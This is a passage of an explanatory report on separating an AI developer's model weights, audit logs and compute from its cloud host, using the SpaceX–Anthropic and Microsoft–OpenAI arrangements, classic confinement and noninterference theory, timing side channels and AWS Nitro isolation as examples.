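# Keeping an AI developer's logs, model weights and compute separate from its cloud host's

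## Who controls what when a model runs in another company's data centre

Companies that train large AI models mostly run them on computers rented from cloud providers, which operate the data centres that house, power and cool the machines. Several of the largest cloud providers also build AI models, so a developer may have to store its most valuable property with a competitor. Keeping the two companies' affairs separate takes both engineering and contracts. The separation also matters to people outside the two companies, who may need to find out what a model did and who was responsible.

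This report refers to four parties. The developer trained the model and owns it. The host owns or operates the data centre. A company that rents capacity from a host is its tenant, and a host that also builds competing models is a rival host. The developer's customers send work to the model, often without knowing whose data centre it runs in. An examiner is an outside body, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, with the right to check what the others did.

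An AI developer needs to keep its compute, model weights and audit trail separate from its cloud host's. Compute, meaning the use of the machines, is scarce, and a host can ration it or give it to someone else. A model's weights are the numbers set by training that are enough to run it. A thief can copy them without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what to a system. The wrong person might read it, or someone might alter it, delete part of it or fail to write it at all.

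SpaceX and Anthropic make a good running example. Anthropic develops the Claude models. SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the rival Grok models, with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). (An S-1 is the form a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, before it first sells shares to the public.) The acquisition included the data centres Colossus and Colossus II. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from the May 2026 version of SpaceX's prospectus, in which SpaceX describes selling Anthropic capacity at both sites and says it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. SpaceX was therefore both Anthropic's host and its competitor, and the two companies shared Colossus II.

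### The layers of a data centre

Whoever controls a lower layer of a data centre can usually stop, and often inspect, whatever runs above it.

The lowest layer consists of the land, the building, the power supply and the cooling. The host controls these or rents them from a landlord. A person with access to the plant room can cut the power, and a person with access to the hall can carry off a disk. Neither act reveals much about what the computers were working on, although a site's power draw shows how hard they are working and when.

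The host normally owns the servers. Most of an AI server's value is in its accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors that do a model's arithmetic many operations at a time. SpaceX, for example, owns the Nvidia chips that Anthropic rents from it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A server board also has a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, with its own network connection. A technician can use it to switch the server off, watch its console or replace its built-in software without going through the operating system that the tenant installed. Hosts rarely give up this access because they need it to repair machines.

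The network connects the servers to one another, to storage and to the outside world. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so it is split across several, which constantly exchange intermediate results over fast internal links during training and use. The host usually runs the switches, so it can record which machines exchange data, how much they send and when.

On many servers the layer above is a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer with its own processor, memory and disk. The hypervisor keeps a table that maps each virtual machine's memory addresses to a portion of the physical memory, and the processor checks every access against it, so a program in one virtual machine has no address that leads to another's data. Virtual machines protect tenants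 from one another far better than from the host, because the host operates the hypervisor, which writes the tables. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can map any tenant's memory into its own and read it. It can also pause a virtual machine and copy its entire state to disk, which hosts do routinely for backups.

Large AI jobs often run without a hypervisor. The tenant rents "bare metal", whole physical servers that run its own operating system directly, so the host loses one powerful means of control. The host still controls the servers' management controllers, the network switches and the power supply.

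The control plane is the host's software for assigning, starting, stopping and monitoring all these machines. When a tenant requests a thousand servers, the control plane checks the tenant's identity and quota, picks idle machines, connects them to a network, loads a starting disk image and begins metering, recording each step. The tenant can manage its own machines through an interface, while the host's staff can manage every tenant's machines.

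The top layer is the tenant's own software, which the developer controls. It includes the operating system, the programs that train the model or serve it to customers, the weights, and the logs of customers' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic has built what it calls a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini reports that this software distributes Anthropic's work over several makes of chip in several companies' clouds, which reduces its dependence on any one of them. It is somewhat like a private control plane, but it can only place work on machines that a host's control plane has already granted.

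This division of control is typical, but a contract can change it. A tenant might bring its own servers and rent only floor space, or insist that its own employees hold the passwords to the management controllers.

### What encryption covers

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble data so that nobody can feasibly recover the original without the key. How well it protects data in a rented data centre depends on who holds the key at each moment. Engineers distinguish three states in which data may need protecting.

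Clouds commonly use two levels of key to protect data at rest, which is data stored on disk. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key-management service, often inside tamper-resistant hardware, so someone who steals only the disk can't read the data. However, the host often runs the key service too. A cautious tenant can keep the master key in its own equipment elsewhere and release data keys only on request, which lets it record every request and stop releasing keys at any time. But once the tenant releases a data key to a machine in the host's building, the host has physical access to the machine holding that key.

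Data in transit, meaning data moving between machines, can be encrypted. The two ends of a connection use public values they exchange to compute the same temporary key, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. The network operator can still see the messages' addresses, sizes and timing. If the connection ends in the developer's serving program, the host's network carries only encrypted text, but if it ends at host equipment that distributes incoming traffic, the host's software handles the unencrypted text. Traffic between accelerators inside a cluster is often left unencrypted for speed.

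Data is hardest to protect while it is in use, because a chip needs a weight's actual value to multiply by it. On ordinary hardware, the weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and a hypervisor or anyone with equivalent control of the machine can read them. The main attempt to prevent this is the trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to shield its contents even from the machine's operator.

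A single request passes through all three states. Suppose a law firm sends Claude a contract to check. The firm's computer encrypts the contract, the host's network carries it to a rented server, and Anthropic's serving program decrypts it there. The program has already loaded the weights from an encrypted disk into the accelerators' memory, where they are readable. The accelerators use the weights to process the contract, and the program encrypts the answer and sends it back. Anthropic's log may contain the contract, the answer and the account name. The host's records show only when a particular machine was busy and how much power and traffic it used. An examiner who wants to read the answer needs Anthropic's log, and would also want the host's records to check that nobody has removed entries from that log.

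When a customer buys Claude through a host's cloud platform instead of from Anthropic, the customer's account is with the host, which does the billing and keeps the account records. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the platforms of Amazon and Google, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report that relies on Reuters.

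### A whole site and a shared one

Anthropic took all the capacity at Colossus 1, unlike at its other SpaceX site. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026) describes full access to the data centre. The site draws more than 300 megawatts and holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). As the only tenant, Anthropic has no neighbour whose programs might interfere with its own or spy on them. But the site still has an operator, and full access to the capacity need not include control of the doors, management controllers or switches. If SpaceX kept control of those, it kept most of a host's powers.

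Two competitors share the Colossus II site. The passage that Willison reproduces gives the sites, the price and the notice period, but not the layout. The companies could use separate halls with their own networks, separate racks on a common network, or separate virtual machines under one control plane. Each successive arrangement leaves more of the separation to software that the host operates. SpaceX's phrase in that passage, "select compute capacity", would fit any of the three.

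In *SpaceX*, the analyst robonomics (2026) estimates from the outside that Anthropic has about 95,000 of the site's 550,000 accelerators and Google another 110,000, together roughly 40% of the total. If that is right, three competing developers share the site. The estimate covers only chips, not which switches or staff the developers share. It also appears to predate the expansion of Anthropic's agreement later in the year.

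The contract would be the natural place to look for the missing detail. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter article by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that in late May 2026 the SEC's staff asked SpaceX what thought it had given to filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX argued against filing them on the grounds that either side could easily leave. The SEC's staff had real powers, but they were asking whether investors needed to see the contract. Securities law is not designed to establish whether the two companies' machines were properly separated.

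SpaceX tells investors it has "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its obligations to customers, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. In the quoted statement, SpaceX does not say who would get less if capacity ran short.

### Suppliers that are also rivals, investors and sales channels

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The companies had amended the terms by 26 October, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC. Infobae reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, and a maximum of $120.5 billion through 2029. That maximum assumes that neither side uses its right to end the agreements early.

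Anthropic gets some of its compute from SpaceX but most of it from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A Wall Street Journal report on a draft of the prospectus, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, gave the amounts Anthropic must pay each of these three whether or not it uses the capacity. The public filing may differ from the draft. All three also invest in Anthropic and buy its products, as Forlini reports, and they resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) gives the sizes of the two largest stakes.

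| Host | Reported commitment by Anthropic | The host's other roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Builds Grok |
| Google | $111 billion (draft) | Builds Gemini; owns nearly 10% of Anthropic through its parent, Alphabet; resells and uses Claude |
| Amazon | $110 billion (draft) | Builds its own models; owns close to 11% of Anthropic; resells and uses Claude |
| Microsoft | $31 billion (draft) | Builds its own models; investor in Anthropic; resells and uses Claude |

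Google is both a host to Anthropic and a tenant of Anthropic's other host, SpaceX. It rents compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

Totals for Anthropic's compute commitments vary, presumably because they include different things. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing, while The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) gives nearly $900 billion in November. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) that $213.8 billion of the commitments in the amended filing are conditional or can be terminated.

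In the S-1 passages that Forlini quotes, Anthropic calls its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". It warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. It also warns that they may "gain insight" into how its business runs and how much compute it requires, and use what they learn to compete with it.

A host can learn about a tenant's plans without breaking any encryption, a risk that readers worried about stolen weights may overlook. Because the host sells and meters the chips, it knows how many the tenant ordered, when it ordered them and how heavily it uses them. A sudden request for tens of thousands of accelerators in one place suggests a new training run. Encrypting the tenant's data at rest, in transit and in use would not hide this. The tenant can limit by contract what the host's employees may do with the information,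 or split its orders among several hosts so that none of them sees the total.

It is harder to say how likely the hosts are to exploit their position. Financial Express calculated that, at the price of Anthropic's share sale, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion, so both would lose money if they crippled the company. Their shares carry no votes and so give them no formal say in how Anthropic is run. But both companies also train their own models, and when chips are short, the divisions building those models will want them. SpaceX's incentives are more direct, since it both earns rent from Anthropic and competes with it.

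A risk factor in a prospectus does not show that anything has happened. Lawyers write these sections broadly, partly so that investors cannot later claim they weren't warned. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but it does not vouch for a prospectus's accuracy, and the cover carries a notice to that effect. I think the disclosures are good evidence that the hosts have the opportunity, but no evidence that any of them has used it.

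Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors. Forlini describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the capacity at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects this capacity to make up a growing share of its compute. The partners' staff will still run the buildings, so Anthropic will still have hosts, but they will not be competitors unless they build models themselves.

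## What it means for two parties on shared infrastructure to be separate

Whoever runs the building, a developer shares it with an operator and perhaps with neighbours. How separate it is from them depends on what they can do to its property. Take something that one party owns on a shared site, such as a set of weights, a log or a block of machines. Another party is fully separate from it if four things are true:

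- **It cannot read it.** It cannot learn the contents or how the owner uses them.
- **It cannot change it.** It cannot alter the thing, or swap in a substitute, without the owner noticing.
- **It cannot disrupt it.** It cannot stop or slow the owner's use of it.
- **It cannot act on it unrecorded.** Whatever it does leaves a record that it cannot erase and that the owner or an examiner can see.

Separation can be one-way. A host may have all four of these powers over a tenant that has none over the host.

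An arrangement can also provide any one of the four protections without the other three. Suppose a developer stores an encrypted backup on a host's disk and keeps the key elsewhere. The host cannot read the backup, but it can delete it or replace today's copy with last month's, and there may be no record of either act. If the developer instead leaves a log unencrypted but adds a digital signature, a code that only the developer can compute and anyone can check, the host can read or delete the log without leaving a trace, but the check will fail if the host alters a line.

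A developer that runs the same model at two companies' sites, each able to carry the whole load, is protected against disruption by either host. Each host could still read or alter the weights in its own machines' memory without keeping a record. A camera in the machine hall that sent its pictures directly to the developer's office would record a technician copying a disk, swapping a part or pulling out a cable, but it would not prevent any of these.

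### Confinement

Three classic papers in computer science make parts of this definition precise. The earliest, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), is about reading. It considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. For instance, a firm might run a supplier's payroll program on its salary records. The firm wants to ensure that the program does its work without passing the salaries to the supplier, which Lampson called the confinement problem. If the program calculates the pay wrongly, the firm can use the wrong figures as evidence for a claim, but it will usually have no sign of a leak.

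The program can leak data in obvious ways, by writing it to a file that its owner will collect later or by sending its owner a message. It can also use channels that nobody built for communication. Many systems block one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, so a program can hold a file open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0. An accomplice reads the signal by trying to open the same file. A program can also alternate between heavy computing and idling, while the accomplice measures how fast its own work runs on the same machine. Lampson called channels like the last one covert channels. He noted that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect on the machine's speed is enough to get a message through, although it may take a long time.

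Even the bill can carry information, since the program's owner must get a copy. Lampson's remedy, which he called masking, lets the customer fix in advance everything outsiders can observe, including the bill and the load on the machine. The supervisor, the system software that runs the other programs, then holds the program to that pattern, slowing it down or generating pointless disk activity if necessary. A customer who finds this too inefficient can instead limit how fast a covert channel leaks information.

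A fixed rent has some of the effect of masking. If a tenant pays the same sum every month however much it uses its machines, as Anthropic's original terms with SpaceX suggest, the bill reveals little about its activity, though the electricity meter still reveals how heavily the machines are used.

### The separation kernel

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, started from an arrangement whose security is easy to understand. Each user has a private machine in a separate room, and a few known cables connect the rooms. Rushby proposed a small program, the separation kernel, to recreate this arrangement by dividing a single computer into compartments. The software in each compartment should be unable to detect any difference between its compartment and a private machine with the same few cables.

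It is hard to show that two compartments have no hidden channels between them. Rushby's method is to cut the known channels and check whether any information still gets through. In software, a channel is an object that both compartments share, such as a memory location X that compartment A writes to and compartment B reads. To cut it, the person checking the kernel replaces X with two separate locations, X1 for A and X2 for B. If A and B are now completely isolated from each other, X was the only channel between them.

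To prove that two parties, A and B, are isolated, the checker examines every operation that the kernel performs. When the kernel performs an operation for A, A's view of the machine must change exactly as it would on a private machine, and B's view must not change. Rushby adds four similar conditions for devices such as disks and for the choice of the next operation.

Rushby's example was a working kernel that the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British government laboratory, had built for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel gave each compartment a permanent block of memory that the others could not reach, but it did not divide up the processor's time. Each compartment ran until it gave up the processor, so one that never did would stop all the others. Rushby considered this a reliability problem, not a security problem, because the whole machine served a single purpose. If two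 competing companies had shared that machine, neither could have read or changed what the other held in memory, but either could have stopped the other's work.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a definition that does not depend on how the system is built. Their machine has users who issue commands. Each command may change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. A history is a list of commands in order, with the user who issued each one.

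In slightly simplified notation, let view(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees after the history *w*. Let *w* − *G* be the same history with every command by members of a group *G* deleted. Then *G* does not interfere with another group *H* if, for every possible history *w* and every user *u* in *H*,

view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* − *G*).

In words, nobody in *H* could ever tell whether *G* had done anything at all.

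Three of the four protections follow from requiring that one party not interfere with the other. If the developer does not interfere with the host, the host sees the same thing whether the developer is training a model or doing nothing, so it cannot read the developer's activity. If the host does not interfere with the developer, the host cannot make any change or disruption that the developer would see. The fourth protection, against unrecorded acts, requires interference, because every act by the host must change what an examiner sees in the audit trail.

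The definition has two limits that matter in a data centre. First, Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model includes everything the machine shows its users, so a delay counts as interference only if the model includes the timing of answers. Second, the definition can be too strict. An encrypted file on the host's disk changes whenever the developer changes the original, so the developer counts as interfering with the host even though the host cannot read the file. Lecture slides from Purdue University contain a similar objection, using the example of a stream cipher, which encrypts a message bit by bit.

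### How a shared queue leaks

A simple example shows how much information can leak through timing alone. It uses a model from *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014). A developer and a rival tenant send jobs to the same machine, such as a storage server. Time is divided into equal slots. Each party can send at most one job per slot, and each job takes one slot to process. The machine processes jobs in the order they arrive. If both parties send a job in the same slot, the rival's enters the queue first.

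The rival sends a job in every slot and notes when each one comes back. It subtracts the slot in which it sent a job from the slot in which the job returned, then subtracts one for processing. The result is the number of slots the job waited, which is also the number of jobs that were ahead of it in the queue.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
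| Developer sends a job | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Wait of the rival's job, in slots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In each slot the rival adds one job and the machine finishes one, so the queue grows only when the developer adds a job too. The rival's wait goes up in slots 3, 4 and 7, so the developer must have sent jobs in slots 2, 3 and 6 and in no others of the first six. The rival learns this without reading any of the developer's data. If the developer had sent nothing, every wait would have been zero, so the developer interferes with the rival if the model counts waiting times among the things the rival sees.

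The rival can't sustain this for long, because the two parties together are sending more jobs than the machine can process. Over a longer period, the rival can use only the capacity that the developer leaves idle. It then learns how many jobs the developer sent between two of the rival's own jobs, but not always the exact slots. But Gong and Kiyavash prove that as the developer's rate falls towards zero, the share of its timetable that leaks approaches 100%, because the rival can then send a job in nearly every slot.

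This is a side channel, in which the victim gives information away by accident, whereas a covert channel needs a program on the inside that sends it deliberately. *Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) describes a side channel on a home internet line. An attacker sent evenly spaced test messages to the victim's router and timed the replies, and the delays clearly tracked the traffic as the victim browsed Yahoo's website. At a data centre, the jobs might be the bursts of data that a training run writes when it saves its progress, and a neighbour who could time them would learn when the run started and stopped.

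Fixed slots close the channel. If the developer has the odd slots and the rival the even ones, the rival's waits no longer depend on the developer. But a slot is wasted whenever its owner has nothing to send, even if the other party has jobs waiting. Lending out the unused slots would bring back part of the leak. If the developer rarely sends anything, the rival then learns the developer's timetable half the time, and Gong and Kiyavash prove that no scheduler can leak less if it follows a fixed rule and never idles while jobs are waiting. Steven Lipner took a similar view in his 1975 reply to Lampson, which Purdue University's slides summarise as saying that closing covert channels reduces performance by an unreasonable amount.

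A host that sells scarce accelerators will be reluctant to leave them idle just to hide from one tenant when another is running jobs. Protection against reading on shared machines therefore usually hides the contents of a tenant's data much better than the pattern of its activity.

### Five means of separation

Rushby and Randell's *A Distributed Secure System* defines a secure system as "one that can be trusted to keep secrets" and stresses the word "trusted". Every means of separation depends on somebody's honesty and competence.

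| Means | Example | Who has to be honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | Separate buildings, machines and cables | Whoever holds the keys and guards the doors |
| Software | A hypervisor or separation kernel | Whoever writes, installs and updates it, usually the host and its suppliers |
| Cryptography | Encrypted disks, signed logs | Whoever holds the keys, and the maker and operator of any machine that uses them |
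| Organisation | A rule that data-centre staff may not pass tenants' data to colleagues who build models | The host's staff and managers |
| Contract | A clause that forbids the host to use what it learns from metering | The host or, if it breaks its word, a court that can discover the breach |

Physical separation is the surest way to eliminate a shared queue, since two machines that share nothing cannot delay each other. Separation by software makes sharing hardware less expensive, but it creates common parts that someone has to check. Cryptography is the only listed method that can protect data from whoever stores it, but it cannot prevent disruption, because a host can switch off a server without a key.

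Separation by organisation or contract differs from the other three means because it leaves a party able to do what it is forbidden to do. For example, a host's employee who is forbidden to read a tenant's memory can often still read it. These two means therefore make a breach of any of the four protections less likely, but not impossible.

A contract clause against disruption has some force, because a tenant notices an outage within seconds and can claim compensation. A clause against the host reading the tenant's data is much weaker because, as Lampson pointed out, a leak usually leaves no evidence. The tenant may never learn that it has a claim unless the host's acts leave a record that the host cannot erase.

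### Why a host is harder to keep out than a neighbour

Two tenants who distrust each other can both rely on the host to keep them separate. Its software isolates them, and a host that let its customers spy on one another would soon lose them. A tenant that distrusts the host has no third party to rely on in this way.

Lampson's rule in 1973 was that if a confined program calls a second program, the second must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. The supervisor cannot be confined, he wrote, so the customer has to trust it. In a rented data centre, the host's hypervisor and control plane do the supervisor's job.

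Rushby's kernel has the same privileged position. When it switches the processor from one compartment to another, it saves the first compartment's working values and loads the second's. His proof shows that the kernel doesn't pass anything between compartments. But the proof doesn't protect the compartments from whoever installs the kernel, who could replace it with a version that keeps copies of those values. The copying wouldn't be visible from inside the compartments, since the kernel is designed to make the shared machine look like a private one.

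A host also needs some access to the machines for metering and repairs. Two unrelated tenants need no channel between them, so a checker can treat any influence of one on the other as a fault. Between a tenant and its host, the checker has to distinguish permitted channels from forbidden ones, and even a permitted channel can carry a forbidden message. Trusted execution environments try to solve part of this problem by relying on the chip's maker, instead of the host, to protect the tenant's data.

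### Three cases

When **one tenant leases a whole building**, no neighbours inside can read, change or disrupt anything, but the landlord still might. Under one kind of lease, the landlord supplies walls, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers, staff and locks. The landlord can still cut the power, but to read or change anything it would have to break in, in front of the tenant's cameras.

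Another kind of lease also gives the tenant the whole building, but the host owns the servers and keeps the management controllers and switches. On ordinary hardware, the tenant then has hardly any of the four protections against the host. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 is probably closer to this kind, since SpaceX owns the chips.

Suppose two rivals rent space in a hall run by a neutral operator, and each has its own servers and switches in a locked cage. Neither can read or change the other's data without getting into the other's cage. Each can still disrupt the other, even by accident, if a fault in its racks trips a shared power supply. Whether either could act unrecorded depends on the operator's door logs and cameras.

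The same cage protects two rivals unequally if one of them is also the operator, as SpaceX is at Colossus II. It keeps Anthropic away from SpaceX's machines, but it keeps SpaceX away from Anthropic's machines only if SpaceX's staff have no key or obey the rules about using it.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, hosts OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft also builds its own advanced models and is free to compete with OpenAI. Microsoft is therefore a rival host, but OpenAI has licensed its models to Microsoft, though a developer would normally hide them from such a host.

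Microsoft (2025) set out those rights in October 2025. They covered OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and included model weights, model architecture and the code for running and adjusting models. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The terms allowed Microsoft to use OpenAI's intellectual property to develop its own artificial general intelligence, within limits on computing power.

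Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft still has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032", but the licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement does not mention weights or research methods. The licence to the models probably still includes the weights, which Microsoft would need to run the models itself.

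If it does include them, OpenAI has agreed to let Microsoft read its weights, so the weights are not separate from Microsoft in that respect. OpenAI still needs to keep them secret from its other hosts. It runs services on Google's cloud and plans to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If Microsoft holds a copy of the weights, their secrecy also depends on how well Microsoft guards that copy.

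Microsoft's power to disrupt OpenAI has shrunk because the April terms let OpenAI serve all its products from any cloud. Microsoft also has a strong financial reason not to disrupt OpenAI. It received $10 billion from OpenAI, nearly 11% of its revenue, in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

Rushby's method of cutting the known cables can be applied here by setting the licence aside and testing what Microsoft could still reach. The licence is a channel that both companies agreed to, so it is not a failure of separation. Without it, what Microsoft could reach on Azure might include the conversations of OpenAI's direct customers, the logs of what its models did, and the timing and size of its next training run. Neither announcement mentions any of these. To protect them from Microsoft, OpenAI needs the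 same encryption, access rules and records as a developer that has licensed nothing to its host.

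## Separating compute

A host can rent out anything from a whole data centre to a share of one chip's time. The more of the equipment a tenant has to itself, the fewer other tenants can read, change or disrupt its work.

### From a whole site to part of a chip

Renting whole servers in a hall shared with other tenants is cheaper than taking a whole site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers such servers in two forms. On a Dedicated Host, AWS's hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines that all belong to one customer. A bare-metal server comes without a hypervisor.

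Bare metal has a risk that AWS, in *Host and Instance Features*, calls "serial single-tenancy". Only one tenant uses the server at a time, but another will use it afterwards. A tenant with direct hardware access might alter the firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine's components) to spy on the next tenant. AWS relies on a security chip in each server to block such changes.

Virtual machines let several tenants share one server. The hypervisor can make them take turns on the same processor cores or reserve cores and memory for each, which is called pinning. AWS pins both. Pinning matters because a processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. If two tenants use the same cache, each can tell when the other has pushed its data out, because its own work slows down. AWS says in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that its customers never share the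 caches closest to the cores, which rules out leaks that depend on sharing them. Tenants on one server may still share a network link, where a queue can leak timing in the way Gong and Kiyavash analysed.

Accelerators need their own separation. Red Hat, a company that sells software for running data centres, describes three ways to give them to tenants:

- **A whole accelerator.** The hypervisor assigns the chip to one virtual machine. A hardware unit checks every memory address that the chip requests and blocks any that lie outside that virtual machine. Red Hat recommends this for training, although the chip stands idle whenever its tenant has no work.
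- **A slice.** Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one chip into several parts, each with its own memory and computing units. The tenants still share the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip. A technique available on some AMD chips separates the drivers too, but slows the work more.
- **A turn.** Several tenants' programs use the whole chip alternately. This wastes the least capacity, but Red Hat warns that it cannot guarantee full isolation.

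Large developers train on thousands of whole accelerators, so the weaknesses of dividing a chip into slices or taking turns on it mostly affect smaller customers. A large developer might still face them if it runs small models on shared chips to save money.

### Networks, storage and leftover data

Dedicated accelerators do not fully protect a tenant if they can exchange data with other tenants' accelerators. The fast links inside a cluster often form a single network, or fabric, that by default lets every accelerator reach every other. The host has to divide this fabric by tenant, as it does the machines.

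In Red Hat's example, a server has eight accelerators, and its fabric links accelerators 0 to 3 in one division and 4 to 7 in another. The scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs, must take these divisions into account. Otherwise it may give one tenant accelerators 1 and 5, which can't communicate quickly, or place two tenants in the same division. Red Hat says such mismatches cause most failures of shared accelerator systems in production, more than hardware limits do, but it gives no figures.

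The ordinary network and the disks also need to be divided between tenants. On AWS's newer servers, a separate card handles both. According to the consultancy Xebia, the card automatically encrypts traffic between two such servers, but not traffic to older ones. It also encrypts local disks with keys that never leave the card. When a tenant gives up a disk, the card deletes the key, which leaves the data on the disk unreadable. Deleting the key is much quicker than overwriting many terabytes.

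Memory also needs wiping, because a program that receives a block of memory can read whatever the last program left there unless something clears it first. *Overview of Security Processes*, a set of notes on an older AWS system, describes a hypervisor that sets customers' memory to zero. Accelerators have their own memory, so clearing the server's main memory is not enough.

Wiping disks matters even at a site with one tenant. SpaceX's AI business built Colossus 1 to run Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Anthropic therefore moved into machines that a competitor had used, and SpaceX will get them back when the agreement ends. If Anthropic encrypts its disks with keys that only it holds, it can make the data unreadable by destroying the keys before it leaves. Otherwise, it has to trust SpaceX to erase the disks.

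### A design meant to lock out the host's staff

These methods mostly protect tenants from one another. AWS has published a design, the Nitro System, that is also meant to protect tenants from AWS's own employees. According to AWS (2024), every server type launched on its EC2 rental service since the beginning of 2018 uses Nitro.

Liguori points out in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that ordinary hypervisors give administrators full access to the machine. AWS's Nitro System has no such administrator account. It moves storage, networking and overall control from the main circuit board to separate cards with their own processors. The hypervisor that remains on the main board does little more than divide up memory and processor cores. A security chip protects the firmware from unauthorised changes. The cards usually share a case and power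 supply with the main board, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, so someone who opens the case can reach them.

AWS's employees maintain these servers by sending commands from a fixed list. The system checks the employee's authority and records each command. AWS says that no command on the list gives access to customers' data and that nobody can log in to a server or read a customer's memory. These restrictions make repairs harder. In rare cases, engineers can't investigate an obscure fault on the machine where it occurred. If the customer asks, they work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

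The company makes the same claim about AI hardware. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), it says its employees cannot access data that customers send to an accelerator, whether an Nvidia chip or one of Amazon's own Trainium and Inferentia chips. According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), AWS has also written the restrictions into its service terms, so a customer who could prove a breach would have a contractual claim.

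NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed the design in early 2023. AWS commissioned the review (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*), which assessed seven claims about access and procedure. According to these claims, AWS's staff have no way to log in to the servers, and neither they nor their maintenance commands can reach customers' content. The claims also state that every command needs authorisation and is recorded, and that the servers run only tested software that carries AWS's digital signature.

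In *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the review, Redford and Kuan (2023) found that the design fully supported all seven security claims. They relied mainly on interviews with Nitro's engineers and on AWS's design documents. They did no practical testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had built any component. They also left out the hypervisor, the cards and their software, most of EC2's control plane, and the physical security of the buildings.

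NCC checked only whether the design could deliver each claim, so it would not have found a programming mistake in the hypervisor. The review is good evidence that AWS did not design a way in for its staff, but much weaker evidence that no way in exists.

Redford and Kuan also argue that AWS has no business reason to give its employees access to customers' data, and that doing so would harm its business. This argument is persuasive for most customers but less so for an AI developer, because Amazon builds its own models and could profit from access to a competitor's.

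The design guards against a dishonest employee better than it guards against AWS itself. One engineer can't install new software on the servers without passing AWS's checks. But AWS writes the software, signs it and runs those checks, and Liguori says AWS can update the system in the background without affecting customers. If the company's leaders decided to add a backdoor, a customer would need an independent way to detect it.

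In 2026 AWS strengthened the part that NCC had left out. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small hypervisor component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS's engineers have proved mathematically that this component keeps unauthorised parties from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data. A computer checked the proof, which Wilson puts at 330,000 lines.

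Like Rushby's proof for the separation kernel, this one depends on certain assumptions. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates the source code into machine instructions, both work correctly. So far it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs, which would give customers better evidence than a review based on interviews.

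### When isolation has failed

Researchers have found several ways across the barriers between tenants. A developer with its own hardware would have avoided some of them.

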